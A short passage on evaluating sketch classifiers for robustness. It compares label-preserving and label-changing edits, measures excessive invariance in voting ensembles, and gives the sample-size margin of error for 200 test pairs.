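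If a test used only label-preserving edits, the two retrained classifiers would score equally, and the results wouldn't show that one of them is now worse overall than the original. The last column is the most useful single score because a classifier that ignores every edit scores zero. It also counts cases where the object changed and the classifier switched to a third category, which is an error but not excessive invariance. With 200 pairs, a rate of 15% has a margin of error of about five points, so smaller differences would be weak evidence that one classifier is better than another.

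These pairs give every classifier the same edits, which makes the comparison fair, but an attacker would look for the weak points of one particular classifier. The experimenter should therefore also search for label-preserving edits that cause errors in each complete system, including any filter or vote.

Some of a voting classifier's excessive invariance is predictable. If a category has more than 80% of the vote for a ten-stroke sketch and each copy keeps three strokes, replacing any one stroke can't change the classifier's label, however large the new stroke is. If that replacement turns the sketch into a different object, the classifier will therefore mislabel it.
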